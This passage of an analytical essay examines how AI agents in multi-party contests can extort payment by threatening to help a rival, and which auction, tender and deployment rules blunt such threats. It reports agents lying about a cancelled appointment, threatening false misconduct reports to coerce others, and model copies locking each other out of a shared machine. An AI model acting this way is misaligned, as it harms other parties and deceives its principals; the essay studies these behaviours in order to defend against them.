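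If K loses nothing by helping R, it can't lose less by burning money. L could attract K to the surrogate threat by giving in to it more often than to the real one, but this would reward K for making threats.

If R pays K 75 for help that costs K 10, K gains 65 by carrying out the real threat. L would have to make the harmless alternative worth more than 65 to K, which amounts to outbidding R. A vengeful K is no easier to divert, because it wants L to lose, and burning money wouldn't make L lose.

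L may not know which of these cases it is in. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a threatener may have private information about what it would lose. If L thinks K would lose 10 by helping R when K would really lose nothing, K will ignore the surrogate goal.

R's interests are another obstacle. Surrogate goals are a type of safe Pareto improvement, a change to bargaining that must leave none of the parties worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. But R is worse off if K burns money instead of helping it, because R then loses to L in a contest it would have won. Oesterheld and colleagues list threats that involve a third agent as an unsolved problem.

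*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that even when players can trade with outside bettors, safe improvements exist essentially only if the players' total payoff varies between outcomes. In a three-player contest where a win is worth 1 and a draw is worth 1/3 to each player, the total is always 1, so one player can gain only at another's expense.

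The bidding example leaves more room for a deal, because winning is worth 100 to L and only 80 to R. Suppose that without a deal, K would carry out a bare threat at a cost of 10. The three could agree in advance that L will win in that case but pay R 85. L would keep 15 instead of nothing, R would get 85 instead of 80, and K would save 10. They would need a way to enforce the agreement and to establish whether K would really have carried out the threat.

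### An instruction for L's agent

An operator that expects its agents to meet many kingmakers could give them this instruction and let other agents read it:

When another agent says it will help a competitor unless it is given something, the threatened agent should find out whether the sender would gain by helping that competitor even if it couldn't influence the threatened agent. If the threatened agent can confirm that the competitor has made the sender a binding offer, it should treat the message as a bid. It should pay no more than is needed to beat that offer, stay within its spending limit, and use a payment that the sender receives only once it can no longer help the competitor. Otherwise, the threatened agent should give the sender nothing, reply once that it doesn't pay to avert threats, and forward the message to its principal. If the principal doesn't answer before the deadline,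 the agent should refuse.

In the earlier example, an agent that follows this instruction loses an average of 60 from each bare threat, while conceding would lose it 30. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the number of threats by more than half, so the instruction doesn't suit an agent that will enter only one contest, or one whose policy K can't see.

The agent will also lose some contests that it could have won by outbidding R. R has no reason to help L confirm R's offer. If the offer is real but L can't confirm it in time, L loses 100 when it could have paid 70.

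Refusing is most expensive when K has already bound itself to its threat, because the agent then loses 100 instead of the 30 it would lose by paying. Letting agents pay whenever K proves that it can't back down would save the operator 70 each time, but other agents can read that exception, and it would give every K a reason to bind itself before making a demand.

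## Which deployment rules prevent the threat?

An operator can prevent threats by changing the contest instead of relying on how L responds. The best first step is to reduce K's power to decide who wins, because without it K has nothing to threaten with. If K still has some of that power, the operator can give K a reason to prefer one result, hide the information K needs, or block the payment.

### Rules that give a loser no say

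Suppose three agents bid 100, 80 and 50 in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, in this case 80. If the lowest bidder raises its bid from 50 to 95, it still loses and pays nothing, but the winner now pays 95. The lowest bidder could therefore demand up to 15 to keep its bid at 50. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the same move would not change the price.

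Economists call an allocation rule non-bossy if no agent can change what others get without changing what it gets itself. The term comes from Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein (1981), in *Strategy-proof Allocation Mechanisms at Differentiable Points*. In symbols, let b be the list of all bids, and let b′ be the same list with only agent i's bid changed. Let xᵢ be what agent i receives and pays, and x what everybody receives and pays. The rule is non-bossy if

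xᵢ(b) = xᵢ(b′) always implies x(b) = x(b′).

*Non-bossiness* (Thomson, 2014) describes the standard example of a rule that fails this test. Agent 1, the kingmaker, never gets anything, but some arbitrary feature of its preferences decides whether agent 2 or agent 3 gets everything.

In the second-price auction, the lowest bidder can raise the price but can't change who wins unless it wins itself. Some public tenders give a losing bidder more power, because they award points for price relative to the lowest bid. Suppose a city gives up to 60 points for quality and 40 × (lowest price ÷ own price) points for price. Bidder L has 44 quality points and bids a price of 80. Bidder R has 50 and bids 100. Bidder K has only 10 quality points.

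| K's price | L's score | R's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 44 + 40 = 84 | 50 + 32 = 82 | L |
| 40 | 44 + 20 = 64 | 50 + 16 = 66 | R |

K scores 50 and loses either way, yet its price determines who wins. The city can remove this power by comparing every price with a figure that it chooses before seeing any bids. But a figure of 80 would favour L, and 40 would favour R.

Auctions have a similar trade-off. Pycia and Raghavan (2022), in *Non-bossiness and First-Price Auctions*, proved that when bidders' values come from the same distribution, the first-price auction is essentially the only single-item auction that is non-bossy, gives the item to whoever values it most, and leaves nobody worse off for taking part. They also report that all the major online advertising exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions between 2017 and 2019, after bidders began to suspect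 that someone was manipulating the prices they paid.

The drawback of a first-price auction is that bidders must guess what the others will bid. An agent that values the item at 100 gains nothing by winning at that price, so it bids less and sometimes loses to an agent that values the item less. Jin and Lu, in *Settling the Efficiency of the First-Price Auction*, found that in the worst case the auction achieves about 86.5% of the best possible value. Brustle, Dütting and Sivan (2022), in *Price manipulability in first-price auctions*, add that this guessing can make bidding unstable.

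An operator may want a rule under which honest bidding is best whatever the others do. *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang, 2023) shows that, for a single item, the only non-bossy rule of this kind that never makes a buyer worse off is to offer the item to one buyer at a time at a take-it-or-leave-it price. The paper's motivating case is a broker who must get the best result for each of two buyers. When two bids would give one client equally good results, the broker can choose the bid that helps the other client. Fixed prices prevent this but can waste value. If the price is 70 and the seller asks R first, R buys the item, which is worth 80 to R but 100 to L. If the price is 110, nobody buys.

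Non-bossy rules do little to protect committees. Every member gets the same decision, so a member that changes the decision also changes its own result. A majority vote between two proposals is therefore non-bossy even if K has the deciding vote and doesn't care which proposal wins. With more than two possible outcomes, the only rules that meet Paes Leme and colleagues' conditions let one member dictate the decision. An operator can protect a committee better by requiring a larger majority, at the risk of deadlock, or by giving votes only to members with a stake in the result.

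These rules also can't control help that K gives outside the process they govern. In the city's tender, K's bid may have no effect on the scores of L and R, but K can still license its card reader to R. The city could require K to license the reader to both bidders on the same terms or to neither. L would then win either way. The city might also get a better system, but K's firm would lose the extra money R would pay for an exclusive licence.

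### Agents that can no longer win

Poker removes players who run out of chips, so they can't influence the rest of the game. An operator could likewise withdraw an agent once it can no longer win, but would also have to deal with any resources the agent still controls. According to a definition quoted in Skeleton Code Machine's *Is kingmaking a problem to be solved?*, a player who can't win has no further use for resources in the game, so it may give them to a friend or use them for revenge.

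Removing K from the contest isn't enough, because K could still use its access to block the other agents. In an example from Anthropic, three copies of one model locked each other out of a shared machine. The operator should therefore also freeze K's unspent budget and end its access to shared files, computing time and administrator accounts. K shouldn't choose who inherits its resources, since that choice could decide the contest.

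Withdrawing K has three drawbacks. The operator may be wrong that K can't win, for example if the disqualified bidder's appeal succeeds. The group may also need K's work. And the withdrawal may determine who wins. If gladiator 5 leaves before the first fight, for instance, gladiator 4 kills gladiator 3. When a rule fixed in advance settles the outcome, K at least can't demand money for its choice, but the agents can still dispute whether it was the right rule.

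A group can withdraw an agent only if the remaining agents can carry on without it. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents arrange a staff meeting while one of them kept making excuses. The meeting often slipped beyond the requested week because nobody had specified how many participants were enough or who could postpone it. In some runs, the professor's agent booked a meeting with everyone else and then cancelled it when the stalling agent objected. An operator can prevent this by deciding before the work begins how many agents must agree.

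Some board-game designers prefer to keep kingmaking. Cole Wehrle, the designer of *Root*, values it because it makes players' relationships and past conduct matter, according to Skeleton Code Machine's summary of one of his talks. The same could be true of agents. If losing agents have no influence, L has one less reason to treat them fairly while it is winning.

### Giving K a reason to care who wins

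If K has to stay in the contest, the operator can try to make one result better for K, most obviously by offering a prize for second place. In the gladiator game, the survivor of the first fight comes second and the gladiator who dies in it comes third.

| First mover | Attacks | Its own place | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Third | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | Third | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | Second | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | Third | 3 |
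| 5 | 3 | Second | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | Second | 3 |

The prize gives only gladiator 4 a reason to prefer one target, so 4 will attack 3 and come second. Gladiator 3 will come third and gladiator 5 will come second no matter whom they attack, so both remain indifferent.

Even gladiator 4 keeps some leverage. Suppose first place pays 100 and second place pays 40. If nobody pays gladiator 4, it attacks 3 and lets 5 win. Attacking 5 instead would cost 4 the second prize, so 5 can ignore a bare threat. But the attack would move 3 from last to first, so 3 could offer up to 100 for it, leaving 4 with 60 after the loss of the second prize. Gladiator 5 would also pay up to 60 to come first instead of second, so 4 can collect about 60. If there were no second prize, 4 could collect 100.

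More detailed scoring can help with gladiator 5. It enters the last fight with a strength of 2 if it attacks gladiator 3, and 1 if it attacks gladiator 4, so a small bonus for remaining strength would make it attack gladiator 3. The bonus doesn't help with gladiator 3, which dies in the first fight and takes away 3 points of strength whichever opponent it attacks. The operator could draw lots to choose gladiator 3's opponent. Gladiator 3 would then have no choice to sell, but the result would depend on chance.

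Tie-breakers can work like small prizes that cost no money. CATAN's *World Championship Tournament Rules* (2025) rank players in the preliminary round of this board-game tournament by games won, then total points, then their share of the points at each table. Suppose a player is stuck on 6 points. If the game ends now, the table total is 28 and the player's share is 21.4%. If another player wins a few turns later, the total is 30 and the share is 20%. So a player who can't win still has a reason to prefer the earlier ending.

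But players who try to improve their own place may also decide who wins. The Thoughtful Gamer's *Losing Propositions Kingmaking As A Design Challenge* gives the example of a player whose best way to move up is to attack whoever is in second or third place. The attack helps the leader, even if the attacker doesn't care about the leader.

The operator can penalize K for interfering instead of rewarding it for one result. Any penalty for following through, however small, defeats a bare threat by an agent that cares only about its own score. The operator could take a deposit from every agent and keep it if the agent secretly helps a competitor. But a deposit ties up money, which may discourage small firms. It also has to be large enough to outweigh any payment from R, allowing for the chance that K isn't caught.

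### What K knows and when it moves

If K doesn't know the standings, it can't be sure that its help would change the winner. Suppose the city keeps the scores secret, and everybody thinks every gap between L and R is equally likely, from L leading by 20 points to R leading by 20. Licensing K's card reader to R alone changes the winner only if L leads by less than 6 points, which has a probability of 6/40, or 15%.

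If winning is worth 100 to L, L should then pay at most 15, even if it is sure K would carry out the threat. If winning is worth 80 to R, R should pay at most 12 for the licence. K has costs of 10, so it could make a profit of at most 2 by helping R, compared with 70 when the scores are public.

Hiding the scores works only if agents can't infer them. The Thoughtful Gamer says players of the long board game *Dominant Species* know only roughly who is ahead, because many points arrive at the end and the board can change a lot in one round. In *Eclipse*, another long game, players can count most of the points before the last turns. AI agents may be better than people at this counting. Hidden scores also deprive honest bidders of feedback, who then can't tell which parts of their bids to improve.

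FIFA changed the timing of World Cup matches for a related reason. At the 1982 tournament, Algeria finished its group matches the day before West Germany played Austria in Gijón, Spain. West Germany and Austria therefore knew that a German win by one or two goals would send them both through and eliminate Algeria. West Germany scored after ten minutes, and neither side tried hard to score again. Since the 1986 tournament, FIFA has started the last two matches in each group at the same time. Neither team in Gijón was a kingmaker, since both gained from the result, but they could arrange it only because they knew exactly what they needed.

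An operator can collect final moves in sealed form and open them together. This prevents the forced stalemate, because K has to choose its move before it sees whether L has accepted the draw. K can still demand money in advance and seal its move once paid. Sealing the moves also stops L and R from improving their bids in response to each other.

Chugh and colleagues propose a message system that could do this. A coordinator gathers everyone's input, works out the result and sends it to everyone at once. In their scheduling tests, which used a simpler group channel, agents running GPT-5.4 sent 20 to 25 times fewer messages than in private pairs. Group messages would also make it harder for K to tell L one thing and R another. But in mixed groups that included Claude Opus 4.8, agents completed the task slightly less often over the group channel than in private pairs, because several replied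 at the same time. Making them take turns would avoid this but slow the group.

Secret votes work by stopping K from proving how it voted. If L pays for K's vote, K can take the money and vote for R without L ever knowing. R can't check K's vote either, so both should pay less for it. K also can't build a reputation by showing later targets that it punished a refusal.

A committee of three is too small to keep votes secret, because if L and R each vote for themselves, the result reveals K's vote. A committee of seven can keep the votes secret if it announces only the winner. L may still be able to influence K's vote despite the secrecy by promising to pay K if L wins, because L then doesn't need to see the vote.

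AI agents pose an extra difficulty because an agent's own log can be used to prove how it voted. The operator therefore has to keep votes out of any record that K can show to others. A principal then can't check how its own agent voted, which is a serious drawback if the agent's judgement is unreliable.

### Limits on payment

*Manipulation through Bribes* (Schummer, 2000) proves that, under broad conditions, an allocation rule can prevent agents from gaining by paying others to misreport their preferences only if it produces the same result whatever the agents report. Such a rule is useless for choosing between agents. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price* interprets its results as showing that no auction can be efficient, reward honest bidding and withstand very simple bribes between bidders.

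*Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* (Hagen, 2023) found a similar limit for a buyer who needs many identical units. If the suppliers can trade money and units among themselves, the buyer must offer a fixed price per unit to be safe from collusion. If they can't, the buyer has more choice, but the rules that resist collusion are still inefficient and may leave the buyer with nothing.

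The operator therefore has to limit the payments themselves. Thomson points out that an operator can enforce this by monitoring and penalising transfers, whereas nobody can prove that an agent has lied about its preferences.

CATAN limits transfers by forbidding players to negotiate a free resource card, either in one trade or over several. For example, a player with too many cards gives an opponent three for one, and they agree to trade back later. This is legal if they agree that the opponent will return all three cards, but not if the opponent will keep one. The rule treats the series of trades as a single deal. An operator would have to do the same to catch an L that pays K by overpaying for a licence it doesn't need. All promises of future trades are non-binding, so K can't rely on being paid later. The first offence brings a warning and the loss of all the cards involved, and further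 offences can lead to disqualification.

The limit must apply to R as well as L. If only L's agent had to obey it, R could buy K's help without competition. Even a limit on both has a drawback, because payments let L keep a contract that is worth more to L than to R. In a market such as Anthropic's Project Deal, the agents are there to trade, so the operator should block only payments between agents in the same contest, and only until the contest ends.

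Magic: The Gathering bans bribes for conceding or drawing a match. *Unsporting Conduct*, a Magic Judges commentary for tournament judges, explains that players may agree to a draw if both decide freely, without coercion or added incentives. An older annotated version of the rule, also by Magic Judges, treats any exchange of the form "if X, then Y" as likely bribery, even if the players only imply it. Players may still agree to share prizes they haven't yet received.

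Read literally, these conditions seem to exclude the forced stalemate, because K backs the offer of a draw with a threat. But cEDH players have openly proposed such draws at tournaments, and Hammond, who is a judge, approved of one. An operator that wants to ban the kingmaker's offer should therefore name it in the rules rather than rely on a general ban on bribery.

### Conduct, complaints and the firms behind the agents

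CATAN's rules also ban the act that K threatens, "intentionally giving another player a win with no benefit to yourself". A player may still help someone else win if this improves the player's own ranking in the preliminary round. The ban therefore covers a K that has nothing to gain, and the risk of disqualification gives that K a reason not to carry out its threat.

Judges may find the ban hard to apply because the rules don't allow disqualification for poor play, so K can help R and call it a mistake. Disqualification also does little to deter a player who is already losing its last game. For an AI agent, the penalty has to reach its principal, who will still be there after the contest.

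The operator also needs someone to receive complaints. CATAN players can pause the game and call a judge at any time, but if they don't report a suspected breach immediately, the result stands. This keeps results final, but it allows interruptions and leaves breaches uncorrected if players discover them too late. An L that K has deceived in a private message may not find out until the contest is over, so the operator could delay payments for a few days.

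AI agents seem able to recognise an open threat. In tests by Smith and colleagues, reviewers that rejected a request after a threat named the coercion 80% of the time. They could have sent the same message to an operator, but complaining achieves nothing if nobody acts on it, as in Vending-Bench.

Agents can also use complaints as threats. In one of Chugh and colleagues' tests, a student's agent threatened to report a professor for discrimination unless the professor's agent cancelled another commitment. The threat worked in 30% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 10% of runs in mixed groups that included Claude Opus 4.8. Agents could use the misconduct reports in Smith and colleagues' scheduling test in the same way. A complaint should therefore have no consequences until somebody has checked it.

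The operator needs reliable records to check complaints. Chugh and colleagues propose that agents sign every message with an identity linked to a known principal and keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. An operator could then use the log to identify an agent that broke the rules and revoke its access. They also suggest a filter that checks incoming messages and can block threats before an agent acts on them. Checking delays every message, and Chugh and colleagues haven't yet measured by how much. A filter could also block a real offer from R that L needs to know about.

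The operator should be able to confirm facts as well. In another test, an agent falsely told a second agent that one of its appointments had been cancelled. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4, the lie always worked. If the operator keeps a register of binding offers, L can check whether R has offered K anything. This protects L against invented offers, but it also makes K's real ones more convincing.

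Finally, the firms can agree before the contest to pay a penalty if their agents threaten to help a competitor. A firm can't escape the penalty by renaming its agent. The agreement takes legal work, which may keep small firms out. The operator should write the agreement, because competitors who negotiate over whom they may help could end up rigging the bids.

### The city's tender with all the measures in place

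Suppose L leads the tender by 4 points and, as in the bidding example, winning is worth 100 to L and 80 to R, and helping R costs K 10. Without protective rules, K can demand 70, or 100 if it can commit to its threat.

The city first compares all prices with a fixed figure, ends K's access to the tender system, and requires K to license its card reader to both bidders or neither. If the reader was K's only asset, K has no leverage left. But if K's engineers could also secretly improve R's bid by 6 points, again at a cost of 10, K can still demand 70, or 100 with a binding commitment.

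Next, the city takes a deposit of 20 from each firm and expects to catch half of any secret help. Helping R now costs K an average of 20, so R's offer supports a demand for only 60.

The city then stops publishing the scores. With the same uncertainty as before, R would pay at most 12 for K's help, less than K's cost of 20. If K had bound itself, L would pay it at most 15.

Finally, the city forbids L and R from paying K or promising it work before the award. It also makes the three firms responsible for their agents and appoints someone to answer complaints before Friday's deadline.

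| Measures added | Demand backed by R's offer | Demand if K can bind itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 100 |
| Fixed price scoring, equal licensing, no access for K | 70, from secret help only | 100, from secret help only |
| Deposit | 60 | 100 |
| Secret scores | 0 | 15 |
| Payment limits, complaints and an agreement between firms | 0 | 15, and only through a deal the city doesn't see |

To punish L, K would now have to spend $20 to do an average of $15 in harm, or about $1.33 per dollar of harm. None of the models in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games was willing to pay that much on average.

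This protection has drawbacks for the city. The firms revise their bids without knowing their scores, the deposit may deter some from bidding, and someone has to be on duty to answer complaints. Most of the protection depends on keeping the scores secret. If an employee leaks them and the firms are willing to break the payment rules, R's offer can again be worth up to 80 and K can again demand 60.
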